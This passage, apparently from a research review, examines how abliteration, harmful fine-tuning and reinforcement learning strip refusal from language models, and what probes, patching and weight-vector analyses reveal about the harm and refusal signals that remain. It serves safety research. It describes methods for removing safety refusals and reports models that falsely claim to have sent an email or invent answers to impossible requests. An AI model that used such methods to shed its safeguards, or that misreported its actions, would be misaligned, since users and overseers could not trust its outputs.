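Kabir and Tiganj also gave their models personality questionnaires, in standard wording and in wording adapted for language models. The questionnaires measured the five broad traits that psychologists commonly use and the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. The profiles differed between methods. The researchers treat them as descriptions of how a model answers standard prompts, not as evidence that it has a personality. Even those descriptions may be unreliable for the fine-tuned models, because a model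 that fails three quarters of the instructions in IFEval may not be using the rating scale as intended.

### Would harmless examples have done the same damage?

These results don't establish that harmful examples damage a model more broadly than rewards for harm do. That would require a control in which the same models were fine-tuned in the same way on 64 harmless examples, and Kabir and Tiganj did not run one. They also used a learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, 100 times higher for fine-tuning than for reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that the greater damage may partly come from such differences rather than from the training objective. Repeated large updates on only 64 examples can easily make a large model overfit, so that it learns those examples while getting worse at other tasks.

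Halloran's results give some reason to suspect this. Only 2% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, and the rest were book passages for the model to complete, yet Llama's IFEval score fell from 79.9 to 30.9. Training on thousands of book passages probably teaches a model to continue text when it should follow an instruction, with or without a few harmful examples. But Halloran did not train a version on the book passages alone, so this comparison has the same gap.

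Studies that used no harmful data find similar losses. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning lowered general ability by 33.2 percentage points on average. One model improved at maths, from 40.6% to 65.0%, but stopped following formatting instructions. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on harmless tasks lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, from 47.5% to 30.6%. Reinforcement learning on the same tasks preserved general ability.

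Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) come closest to providing the missing control in *RL's Razor*. They used both reinforcement learning and fine-tuning to teach a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model maths, science and tool use, with dozens of settings, and compared models that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left older abilities almost unchanged, while fine-tuning weakened them. Kabir and Tiganj's contrast between the two kinds of training therefore appears even when the training data contains nothing harmful.

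Shenfeld and his co-authors explain the difference by where the training answers come from. Take the invented model from the theory section, which complies with 2% of harmful requests. Suppose that it gives a clear answer 1.5% of the time and a rambling one 0.5% of the time, and that training simply rewards any compliance. Among all the models that always comply, the one closest to the original in KL divergence keeps these proportions:

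new probability = old probability / total old probability of the rewarded answers

This gives 0.015/0.02 = 75% clear answers and 25% rambling ones. Under certain idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a yes-or-no reward ends at exactly this split. The result of fine-tuning depends on the supplied answers, and if someone else wrote them in an unfamiliar style, the model has to learn that style too.

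The researchers tested this account with a small image classifier. They fine-tuned it on the correct labels closest to the original network's own outputs, and it forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning. So the choice of training answers can matter more than the choice of method. The link between drift and forgetting looks weaker in language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between a model's KL divergence from its starting point and its losses on other tasks.

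Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute that the source of the answers is decisive. They fine-tuned two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to use tools. The version trained with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on a set of older abilities. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, gentler fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere. If the same holds for harmful data, some of the damage in Kabir and Tiganj's models came from the fine-tuning settings.

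Lower learning rates do not always limit the damage, though. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained a Qwen3 base model briefly on reasoning problems, and its IFEval score fell from 64.2% to 54.3% at the higher rate but to 40.5% at the lower one. Without a control in the same models, nobody can say how much of the damage to the models fine-tuned on harmful content came from that content, the source of the answers or the training settings. Those models show the effect of only one intensive round of training, which limits what their poor results on every later test can establish.

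### Do the models still judge requests as harmful?

Kabir and Tiganj next asked each model to assess harmful requests without answering them. The model rated how far each request violated policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how likely a helpful answer would be to contain usable harmful guidance. They turned each rating into a multiple-choice question with lettered options and recorded the probability the model gave each letter, so that a model could not be penalized for a badly formatted answer.

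The reinforcement-trained models largely kept the aligned models' judgements. They rated requests as ones a safe assistant should refuse, but complied when asked directly. The fine-tuned models' judgements were much weaker. Reading the probabilities of the answer letters avoids formatting problems, but a model still has to understand the question and the scale, so the weaker judgements could reflect a general loss of ability rather than a specific loss of harm recognition. Other researchers have looked for harm recognition in the activations of fine-tuned models, a method that doesn't require the model to answer questions.

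The models' self-reports were nearly useless as a guide to their behavior. The abliterated and reinforcement-trained Qwen models described themselves as no more likely than a typical assistant to comply with harmful requests. The corresponding Llama models described themselves as more likely to comply, but so did the aligned Llama, and all three still rated themselves as very likely to refuse. A model can apparently rate a request accurately and still be poor at predicting how it would respond.

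The most striking difference appeared when the models were given a short instruction before answering a harmful request. They were to consider whether the request was unsafe, whether a safe assistant should refuse and whether an answer would enable harm. With no change to the weights, the reinforcement-trained Qwen's average harm score fell from 4.99 to 1.53, on a scale where 1 is the minimum, and the reinforcement-trained Llama's fell from 4.98 to 2.56. The fine-tuned models' scores barely changed.

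Qwen's harmfulness fell by about 87% of the largest possible drop, and Llama's by about 61%. The instruction did not say that the requests were harmful, so the models must still have been able to recognize this themselves, even though by default it no longer led them to refuse.

The fine-tuned models' failure to respond to the safety instruction is harder to interpret. The test requires a model to follow instructions as well as recognise harm, and IFEval shows that these models had become very bad at following instructions of any kind. Arditi and colleagues' abliterated Llama-2, which could probably still follow instructions, became much safer when its system prompt told it to avoid harm. A fairer test of the fine-tuned models would also include an equally short instruction unrelated to safety, such as to answer in French. If a model ignored both instructions, the result would not show whether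 it could recognise harm.

### Comparing the activations

To see how much each method had changed the models internally, Kabir and Tiganj ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts through them and recorded the activations at every layer. They compared each altered model with the aligned one using two measures of how similarly two models arrange the same prompts relative to one another. If the arrangements match, prompts that are close together in one model are also close together in the other.

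The first measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let X be a table of one model's activations, with a row for each prompt. Multiplying X by its own transpose gives K = XXᵀ, a table with one number for the similarity of each pair of prompts. The second model's activations give a similar table, L. Centring both tables removes the effect of the average activation, and then

CKA = ⟨K̄, L̄⟩ / (‖K̄‖ · ‖L̄‖)

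The bars mark the centred tables. The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator rescales it so that identical arrangements score 1 and unrelated ones score 0.

As an invented example, suppose each model represents a prompt as a single number, and the aligned model assigns 1 to each of two harmful prompts and −1 to each of two harmless ones. A second model that assigns 3, 3, −3 and −3 to the same prompts has a CKA of 1 with the aligned model, because only the scale differs. A third model assigns 1, 1, 1 and −3, so one harmless prompt gets the same number as the harmful ones. Its CKA with the aligned model is 4²/(4 × 12) ≈ 0.33.

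A model that gives −1, −1, 1 and 1 also scores 1, although its values for the harmful and harmless prompts are swapped. CKA measures whether the model still separates the two groups but not how later layers use that separation, so two models with a perfect score could behave in opposite ways.

The second measure, representational similarity analysis (RSA), computes the distance between every pair of prompts in each model. Here the distance depends on the angle between the two prompts' activations. RSA then measures how well the two models' lists of distances correlate.

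In both model families and on both measures, the reinforcement-trained model was the most similar to the aligned model across the layers, and the fine-tuned model was the least similar. The reinforcement-trained model was also closer to the abliterated model than the fine-tuned model was. This places one harmful training method nearer to a reversal method than to the other harmful training method, which counts against the expectation that all harmful training changes a model in the same way.

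Shenfeld and colleagues found much the same gap after harmless training. They measured similarity on random Wikipedia paragraphs, using a variant of CKA based only on each text's nearest neighbours. Similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after fine-tuning. The extra drift in Kabir and Tiganj's fine-tuned models may therefore have little to do with harm.

CKA can also miss changes that matter for refusal. The main comparison used only harmful prompts, and centring subtracts their average activation, so CKA would not change if a method shifted the activations for all of them by the same amount in the same direction. But the refusal direction is the difference between the average harmful and average harmless activations. CKA on harmful prompts can therefore stay high even if the signal that produces refusals changes a lot.

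The small sample is another concern, since there were only 128 harmful prompts and each activation in these models has several thousand dimensions. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows with random data that uncorrected CKA depends heavily on the ratio of samples to dimensions and can make unrelated activations look similar. Kabir and Tiganj do not mention a correction. Corrected estimates can also be too low. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) found that a popular estimator can come arbitrarily close to zero for perfectly matched activations when researchers sample only some of the inputs and neurons. The prompts and dimensions were the same for all three methods, so their order is more trustworthy than the exact values.

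### From one kind of harm to others

Kabir and Tiganj also trained six more versions by reinforcement learning, each on eight requests from a single category, such as privacy or deception. They tested every version on 16 categories. Compliance was high in almost all of them, and only modestly higher in the category a version had trained on.

So little training probably weakened something that all the categories of harmful request share, as with the ten examples that Qi, Zeng and colleagues used. This would fit with alignment being a single gate. Spreading from one kind of harmful request to another is a smaller step than emergent misalignment.

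The six versions in each family also had very similar activations, which the researchers interpret as convergence on a shared unsafe geometry. A simpler explanation is that all six started from the same aligned model and reinforcement learning changed them only a little, so they would resemble one another whatever they had learned. The evidence for convergence would be stronger if the versions resembled one another more than they resembled the aligned model, and if similar amounts of harmless reinforcement learning did not produce the same pattern.

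### Restoring the refusal direction

The last internal test tried to repair the models. Let v be the aligned model's refusal direction, with length one, and let h be the altered model's activation at some layer. The component of h along v is α = hᵀv. For the same prompt, the aligned model has its own component, α_aligned. The repair changes only this component:

h_repaired = h + λ(α_aligned − α)v

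Setting λ = 0 changes nothing, λ = 1 returns the component to its aligned value, and a larger λ moves it past that value. The researchers tried different layers and strengths, reported the best result for each model, and used random directions as a control.

The repair restored refusal strongly in the abliterated models, partly in the reinforcement-trained ones and hardly at all in the fine-tuned ones. The order was the same for Qwen and Llama. Kabir and Tiganj conclude that abliteration makes a local deletion, that reinforcement learning keeps most of the refusal geometry but changes how it drives behaviour, and that fine-tuning causes a broad drift that no single direction can undo.

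This result is close to guaranteed for abliteration. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, the refusal direction was (0.6, 0.8), and the original output of (4, 5) had a component of 6.4 along it. Abliteration reduced that component to 0 by changing the output to (0.16, −0.12). The repair adds 6.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.84, 5.12), which restores (4, 5). Suppose another method had instead moved the output from (4, 5) to (8, 2). Its component along the refusal direction would still be 0.6 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 6.4, so the repair would add nothing. Because the repair restores what abliteration removes, the test would have favoured abliteration even if the other methods had made equally small and simple changes in a different direction.

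In a real model, the repair acts at one layer while abliteration edits every layer, so the repair was not quite guaranteed to work. Its success confirms that the rest of the abliterated model can still turn the signal into a refusal, but we can't use it to rank the three methods by how deeply they changed the model.

The comparison between the two kinds of trained model is more informative, because neither training method targets the refusal direction. The researchers measured how far apart harmful and harmless prompts still were along that direction. Abliteration left almost no gap, as intended. The reinforcement-trained models kept substantially more of the gap than the fine-tuned ones, so they were complying even though much of the signal that normally accompanies refusal was still there. This fits their response to the safety instruction and is hard to reconcile with the idea that every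 compliant model has lost the same thing.

Their partial repair should be interpreted with some caution. If a model has kept most of its component along v, restoring the aligned value adds little, so much of the improvement may have come from values of λ above 1. Arditi and colleagues showed that adding enough of the refusal direction makes even an aligned model refuse a question about yoga. The repair scores cover only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would score well. The fine-tuned models may have failed to recover because refusal no longer depends on this direction, or because they were too damaged to produce a proper refusal.

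### Compliance with impossible requests

Abliteration and reinforcement learning make the cleanest comparison in the study. Both left maths, programming and instruction following almost intact, so general damage cannot explain one large behavioural difference between them. Kabir and Tiganj asked the models about things that do not exist and counted how often they accepted the false premise and made up information. The researchers later trained the reinforcement-trained models for 50 more steps on 16 prompts, rewarding them for admitting that a request was impossible or unanswerable.

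| Model | Aligned | Abliterated | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement-trained | Reinforcement-trained, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 60.8% | 75.5% | 96.8% | 98.8% | 78.8% |
| Llama | 16.0% | 12.5% | 98.3% | 97.0% | 2.0% |

Abliterated Llama was about as careful as the aligned model, while the reinforcement-trained Llama made something up almost every time. It had apparently learned to go along with any request, not only harmful ones, probably because every prompt in its training was a harmful request and it was never rewarded for saying that it could not help. Deleting the refusal direction does not train the model to go along with requests in this way.

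The difference was smaller in Qwen, where the aligned model already made things up most of the time and abliteration made this somewhat worse. When asked to send an email, the aligned Qwen said that it had no way to do so. The abliterated and fine-tuned versions claimed to have sent it, and the reinforcement-trained version wrote the message without mentioning that it could not send it.

The extra training restored much of the caution but few of the refusals. Compliance on the pooled harmful benchmarks fell from 74.4% to 73.6% for Qwen and from 80.7% to 75.6% for Llama. Llama ended up more cautious about invented things than the aligned model had been.

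## What a model still recognises after it stops refusing

Kabir and Tiganj's tests left it unclear whether their fine-tuned models had lost the ability to recognise harm or only the ability to report it. Researchers can examine a model's activations to help answer this without relying on what the model reports.

### Probes and patching

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. A researcher picks a layer, runs labelled prompts through the model, records the activation vector x for each prompt, and fits weights w and an offset b so that the score

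s = w · x + b

is high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. The simplest choice of w is the difference between the two groups' average activations, which Arditi and colleagues also used to find the refusal direction. This causes a problem. An aligned model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so a probe fitted to it could be detecting harm, refusal or both.

The usual measure of a probe is its AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same even when the scores change a lot. Suppose a probe gives two harmful prompts scores of 3 and 2, gives two harmless prompts −1 and −2, and labels anything above 0 as harmful. If further training of the model lowers every score by 4, the harmful prompts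 get −1 and −2 and the harmless ones get −5 and −6. The AUC is still 1, but the probe now labels all four prompts harmless.

A high AUC shows that a simple classifier can extract information from the activations, but not that the model uses this information, or even that the information is about harm. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on prompts whose harmless examples, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, contained alarming words. This should have forced the probes to rely on more than vocabulary. On a separate set of prompts, they still flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful.

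Activation patching tests whether an activation affects what the model does. The researcher runs a model on two prompts, or two models on the same prompt, copies an activation from one run into the other, and lets the remaining layers continue from there. One way to report the result is as a share of the behaviour restored:

recovery = (patched − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If an aligned model refuses 92% of harmful requests, fine-tuning lowers that rate to 2%, and patching raises it to 47%, then recovery is 45 of the 90 percentage points lost, or one half.

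Patching provides causal evidence, which a probe alone cannot. But copying a whole activation vector doesn't show which part of it mattered. And even if patching one layer restores a behaviour, that behaviour may also depend on other layers.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

To distinguish harm recognition from refusal, researchers need cases where one occurs without the other. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used harmful requests that aligned models had answered and harmless requests that they had refused. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn. Models had refused much less when the researchers deleted these markers, which suggested that refusal forms there.

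When a model had answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request were closer to those for other harmful requests, but at the end of the prompt, a few tokens later, they were closer to those for other requests it had answered. Harmless requests that the model had refused followed the same pattern. So the activations seem to reflect harm before they reflect the decision to refuse.

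Zhao and colleagues computed a harm direction from the activations at the end of the request. In Llama 2, they report a cosine of only about 0.1 between this and the refusal direction (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle). Abliteration, which removes the refusal direction, should therefore leave √(1 − 0.1²), or about 99.5%, of the harm direction's length.

Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, so we can't tell from refusals what each direction represents. The researchers therefore added a question after the request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

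The result for the harm direction is good evidence that this direction does more than promote refusal words, because otherwise it would have produced "No". The result for the refusal direction is weaker evidence, because "No" is both a refusal word and the correct answer for a harmless request. In reply to a reader's question about this, Zhao and colleagues suggested that the refusal direction may elicit refusal words rather than represent a decision to decline.

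The harm direction works better in some models than in others. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) repeated the test in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* and flipped 33% of replies in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. In a stricter test that matched the size of the change and compared it with random directions, the harm direction flipped none of Llama's replies.

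Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, separated the signals in another way. They disabled the attention heads (the separate units that make up the attention part of a layer) that contributed most to refusal, then fitted a probe for harm to the activations that remained. To isolate refusal, they used a difference of differences:

refusal = (harmful, heads on − harmful, heads off) − (harmless, heads on − harmless, heads off)

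The second bracket removes whatever these heads add to every prompt, harmful or not. In early layers the harm and refusal directions pointed almost opposite ways, with a cosine of about −0.9, but in deep layers they were about as unrelated as random directions.

Harm and refusal have separate directions, but recognising harm can still lead a model to refuse, more often in some models than in others. Wu and colleagues added the harm direction while models answered 100 ambiguous but innocent prompts. Qwen2.5-7B gave a harmful reading to 96% of them, up from 8%, and refused in 94% of those cases. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reading to 42% but refused in fewer than 10% of those cases. It mostly wrote something dark and attached a warning.

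The researchers also disabled the refusal heads and made the harm signal up to 20 times stronger, and the model still never refused. This is partly to be expected, because they had chosen those heads for their role in producing refusals. *HARC* (2026) reports that the harm and refusal directions are distinct both in the prompt and in the answer as the model writes it.

### Harm recognition after harmful fine-tuning

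Wu and colleagues' main experiments covered only aligned models, but Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. These models stopped refusing, but Zhao and colleagues report that the fine-tuning had minimal effect on harm recognition, which they measured by whether a request's activations lay closer to the group for harmful requests or the group for harmless ones.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested whether six aligned models from four families still recognised harmful prompts after fine-tuning. They fitted a probe to each aligned model, fine-tuned the model on up to 100 harmful examples, and applied the same probe without refitting it. After 100 examples, the probe's AUC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995 across 72 measurements. One of the study's two controls, a classifier that saw only which words a prompt contained,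 scored 0.834 to 0.846. Much of the apparent harm recognition could therefore come from vocabulary, although the probe did better than this control in 67 of the 72 measurements.

The other control was the base models, which had no alignment training. Probes separated harmful from harmless prompts in three base models with an AUC of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 in their aligned versions. Most of this signal therefore comes from pretraining, so the probes are a poor test of whether a model has kept its alignment. A model that had fully reverted to its base version would also pass.

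The signal also shifted, as in the example where every score dropped by 4. With its original threshold, the probe classified at most 60% of prompts correctly in 49 of the 72 measurements. Adjusting the threshold using only harmless prompts fixed this only sometimes, with accuracy ranging from 45% to 97% in four of the models. If later layers respond only when the harm signal passes a certain level, a shift like this could stop a model from refusing even though it can still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probe results are compatible with this explanation but don't test it.

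Lee and colleagues used patching to find where refusal could be restored. They ran the aligned and fine-tuned models on the same tokens and copied the aligned model's activations into one layer of the fine-tuned model, for the prompt and every token of the answer. Copying into early layers did little, but beyond a certain depth, around layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B, refusal returned abruptly. The later layers could evidently still turn the aligned model's activations into a refusal, even with their fine-tuned weights.

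Freezing the layers up to that depth did not protect refusal. When the researchers froze the first 18 of Llama's 32 layers and repeated the fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, refusals still fell from at least 92% to at most 1%, and the depth at which patching restored them moved up to layers 27 and 28. Patching had located the damage from one round of training, but another round could do the same damage in different layers.

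Across the six partly frozen models, an automatic classifier rated 30% of answers to harmful requests as safe even though they contained no standard refusal, compared with 7% after unrestricted training. Two thirds of that 30% included an explicit legal or ethical warning. Counting only refusals would suggest that these models had lost their safeguards completely, even though recognising harm still affected many of their answers. Orgad and colleagues find a related separation in the weights between producing harmful answers and recognising harm.

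### Fine-tuning without one common mechanism

In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) were the first to compare how different kinds of fine-tuning remove refusal. They trained one copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten harmful requests with compliant answers. They trained another on ten examples that gave the model a new identity and had it introduce itself before answering, a method Qi, Zeng and colleagues had used on GPT-3.5 Turbo. For both copies, the harm score of the answers rose from nearly 1 to about 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 5.

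The researchers first used patching to trace the harm signal through the aligned model. They paired each harmful request with a harmless version that differed in as few words as possible, such as a question about making a pie instead of a bomb. They copied activations from the harmful run into the harmless one and measured how much this restored the model's preference for starting with "Sorry" rather than "Sure". Information about the harmful words reached the markers that follow the request at around layer 10 and the end of the prompt at around layer 14. Later layers turned it into a refusal. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that refusal appears after the end of the request.

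Leong and colleagues then fitted probes to the aligned model's activations at the end of the prompt and applied them to both trained copies. In the aligned model, the probes easily distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones from about layer 14 onward. In the copy trained on harmful answers, they did so in the middle layers but became much worse after about layer 19. In the copy with the new identity, they performed almost as they had in the aligned model at every layer.

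Training on harmful answers moved the activations for harmful requests much further than those for harmless ones, while training a new identity moved both by about the same distance. If the new identity also moved both in the same direction, the gap between them would not have changed, which would explain why the harm signal remained.

Leong and colleagues found that the signal weakened after layer 19, whereas Zhao and colleagues report that harmful fine-tuning barely affects harm recognition. The two groups measured at different tokens. Leong and colleagues measured at the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations mainly reflect refusal, so part of what faded may have been the refusal signal. Loss of that signal can't explain all of the fading, because the copy with the new identity also stopped refusing but kept its signal at the same token.

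The activations of the copy with the new identity still distinguished harmful requests about as well as the aligned model's, but this didn't make it any safer. When Leong and colleagues started the models' answers with words of refusal, both copies often went on to give harmful content. The copy with the new identity almost always did, more often than the copy whose harm signal had faded.

Direct training also works through more than one mechanism. Training on harmful answers weakened the harm signal in the late layers, but training a new identity did not. Kabir and Tiganj's reinforcement learning also seems to have left most of the model's harm judgement in place. Leong and colleagues studied one 7-billion-parameter model with ten examples of each kind, so layer 19 probably isn't special in other models. Still, one model is enough to show that two forms of fine-tuning can produce the same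 level of harmful compliance with different internal states.

### Moral judgement after abliteration

In a September 2026 study, Reblitz-Richardson tested whether removing the refusal direction also damages a model's understanding of right and wrong. Reblitz-Richardson edited three aligned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters so that one chosen layer in each could no longer write along the refusal direction, then measured refusals on harmful requests not used to find the direction, and moral judgement on 48 scenarios with fixed answer options. The study also used probes fitted to detect moral content in the activations.

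| Model | Refusal before | Refusal after | Moral judgement before | Moral judgement after | Moral probes before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | 0.575 | 0.000 | 0.750 | 0.790 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.875 | 0.812 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.900 | 0.475 | 0.750 | 0.604 | 1.0 |

The moral probes stayed at perfect accuracy in all three models. Their accuracy could have stayed perfect even if the edit had weakened the moral content, as long as that content was still easy to detect. Reblitz-Richardson fitted new probes after the edit, so the result shows that the information was still there, but not that the rest of the model could still use it in the same way.

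Llama's probes were perfect after the edit, but the model got 29 of the 48 scenarios right instead of 36 (75%). Deleting random directions of the same size left its accuracy at around 74.7%, so general damage doesn't explain the drop. At half strength, the edit had already lowered moral judgement accuracy by 8 percentage points while the model still refused 90% of harmful requests, so someone trying to remove only refusal would have damaged its moral judgement first. The changes in OLMo and Qwen were no larger than those from deleting random directions.

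Llama's remaining refusals are probably due more to the edit, which covered only one layer, than to the model. Kabir and Tiganj's abliterated copy of the same model complied with most harmful requests.

Refusal may depend on different information in different models, which could explain the difference in moral judgement. Reblitz-Richardson tested this by patching between matched pairs of requests, copying only the part of the activation along a few directions associated with moral content. In OLMo, 3 such directions reproduced 46% of the full patch's effect on moral judgement and 27% of its effect on refusal. With 16 directions, the figures were 66% and 24%. Refusal seemed to depend on a narrow signal of harm, while moral judgement used more information. The gap between the two effects is uncertain because there were only 42 pairs, and a confidence interval for one version of it includes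 zero.

In Llama, patches restricted to moral content reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on moral judgement. If refusal and moral judgement draw on much the same content, the refusal direction will probably contain some of it, and deleting that direction will do some damage to the model's judgement.

The study also traced the origins of the moral and refusal directions in OLMo, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. The moral directions formed during pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning rotated them by about 40 degrees, and later stages left them almost unchanged. The refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with its nearest equivalent in the base model. That is about twice the value expected for unrelated directions, but still so low that alignment training must have built most of the refusal direction instead of strengthening an existing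 one. Combined with Lee and colleagues' results for base models, this suggests that recognition comes mainly from pretraining and refusal mainly from alignment.

However, moral judgement differs from harm recognition. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, about 85% of the harm direction lay outside the moral directions. A model could keep its moral judgement but lose some of its ability to recognise harmful requests, or the reverse.

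### One direction, several or a cone

Abliteration removes refusal cleanly only if refusal depends on one direction and nothing else depends on that direction. Arditi and colleagues successfully deleted one direction, but their result doesn't establish whether other directions can also produce refusals.

Refusal might instead depend on several directions, or on a cone, which contains every mixture a·u + b·v where a and b are not negative. If u and v each trigger refusal, so does every direction between them. Suppose u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8). Deleting u reduces v to (0, 0.8), so four fifths of that refusal signal would remain. An edit that deletes only u could then work on some requests and fail on others, depending on which mixture each request produced.

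Some evidence suggests that refusal depends on more than one direction. Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, describes work by Piras and colleagues that found several refusal directions in each layer. Deleting them reduced refusals as much as other methods did and changed the model's other outputs less. Reblitz-Richardson found no single direction that worked in GPT-OSS-20B. The best usable candidate reversed 4% of refusals, and another removed 88% only by making the model incoherent.

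The number of components that contribute to refusal doesn't show how many directions it occupies, because dozens of attention heads can all write along the same direction. Reblitz-Richardson describes refusal in both GPT-OSS and OLMo as a cone, partly because many components contribute to it. In OLMo, it takes 67 attention heads to account for 80% of the heads' total contribution, but deleting one direction from the model's weights removed all its refusals.

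*Latent Adversarial Training (LAT) improves the representation* gives another reason to keep them separate. It studied a form of safety training that spread refusal over more components of the activations than standard training did. Refusal directions computed from the resulting model worked better for removing refusals, including in other models, although one might expect the wider spread to make refusal harder to delete.

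How one deletes the direction also matters. Reblitz-Richardson removed a refusal direction from OLMo's activations at one layer during generation, instead of editing it out of the weights. Refusals rose from 62 to 78 out of 100, with 33 requests newly refused and 17 newly answered. Deleting random directions did not change which requests the model refused. The new refusals are hard to explain if the direction simply switches refusal on.

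### What the refusal direction contains

The usual method compares harmful requests with unrelated harmless ones, so it might compare a request about hacking with a question about cooking. The average difference then reflects topic as well as harm and refusal. Petrov tried to remove the effect of topic by writing harmless requests on the same subjects, such as defending a network, and extracting new directions from a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model.

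Directions found with topic-matched comparison prompts did not stop the model from refusing, although matching the topics should have given a purer refusal direction. The model still refused at least nine of the ten test requests at every layer and strength tested. Deleting the directions found with ordinary comparison prompts eliminated all ten refusals at any of six layers.

Petrov attributes the failure to the small size of the topic-matched difference, which was about a tenth as large as the ordinary one and would make the resulting edit too weak to matter. But the standard formula for abliteration divides the difference by its length, so a small difference produces as strong an edit as a large one. Petrov's explanation works only if his method skipped that step. The directions may instead have pointed slightly the wrong way, because a small difference is harder to estimate accurately.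 Petrov also compared the directions with activation differences from 18 pairs of same-topic requests, in which the model refused one request and answered the other. By this measure, a version of the topic-matched directions captured 60.2% of the refusal signal, compared with 68.9% for the ordinary directions.

The experiment used one small model with an unusual architecture and only ten test requests, so it doesn't show that topic-matched comparisons always fail. It does show that deleting a direction can stop a model from refusing even if that direction also represents things other than refusal. A successful deletion therefore establishes only that refusal depended on something along that direction.

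The deletion is quite selective in some respects. Aaliyan's *Two Refusals or One?* compared refusing harmful requests with admitting to not knowing an answer, which can look similar. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions for the two behaviours had an average cosine similarity of 0.049. Deleting the harmful-request direction cut refusals from 98% to 16%, but the model still admitted ignorance about as often, at 88% compared with 82% before. This agrees with Kabir and Tiganj's finding that their abliterated Llama remained careful about things that don't exist.

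Abliteration is therefore a clean deletion in terms of the matrix arithmetic, since the edited weights write nothing along the chosen direction. Whether the model loses anything besides refusal depends on the model and on what one measures. Llama kept its ability to admit ignorance but lost some of its moral judgement. In Reblitz-Richardson's test, Qwen2.5-7B kept its moral judgement, but it became worse at recognising toxic statements in Kabir and Tiganj's test.

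## Is harmful training the reverse of alignment training in the weights?

Abliteration removes a direction that researchers choose in advance, so its effect on the weights is easy to write down. Training can change billions of weights at once, in a pattern nobody chooses. Researchers can still compare the changes from two training runs by treating each set of changes as a vector, a list of numbers showing how much each weight changed.

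Ilharco and colleagues called this approach task arithmetic. Their task vector is the change that fine-tuning on a task makes to a model:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_original

The alignment delta δ is a vector of this kind, where the task is all of alignment training. Adding λτ to a model's weights should strengthen the trained behaviour, and subtracting λτ should weaken that behaviour. The researchers chose the strength λ by testing on separate data.

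If harmful training were exactly the reverse of alignment training, its vector h would equal −δ, and the cosine between h and δ would be −1. If the two kinds of training changed unrelated things, the cosine would be close to 0. Ilharco and colleagues found cosines close to 0 for most pairs of image classification tasks. The largest exceptions were pairs of similar tasks, such as digit-reading tasks.

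In the toxicity experiment described earlier, subtracting the effect of training on toxic comments lowered the share of toxic outputs from GPT-2 Large to 0.8%. Fine-tuning the original model on non-toxic comments instead lowered it only to 1.8% and did slightly more damage to the model's ability to predict ordinary text. So even in this simple case, subtracting the effect of bad examples and training on good ones led to different models.

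GPT-2 had no alignment training, so the subtraction can't have restored anything alignment had added. Moving the weights away from toxic text was enough to reduce toxicity.

### Safety vectors made by training toward harm

Some repair methods assume that harmful training and safety training are opposites. When fine-tuning on ordinary data makes an aligned model lose some of its refusals, these methods add a "safety vector" to the weights, which should bring the refusals back.

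The alignment delta is the natural candidate for this vector. But Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, point out that it mixes safety with helpfulness, because common alignment methods train both at once. Their method, RESTA, instead makes an aligned model harmful on purpose and flips the sign of the change:

safety vector = −h = θ_aligned − θ_harmful

The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers to get h. They argue that harmful fine-tuning leaves a model's general usefulness intact, and if so, h should isolate safety.

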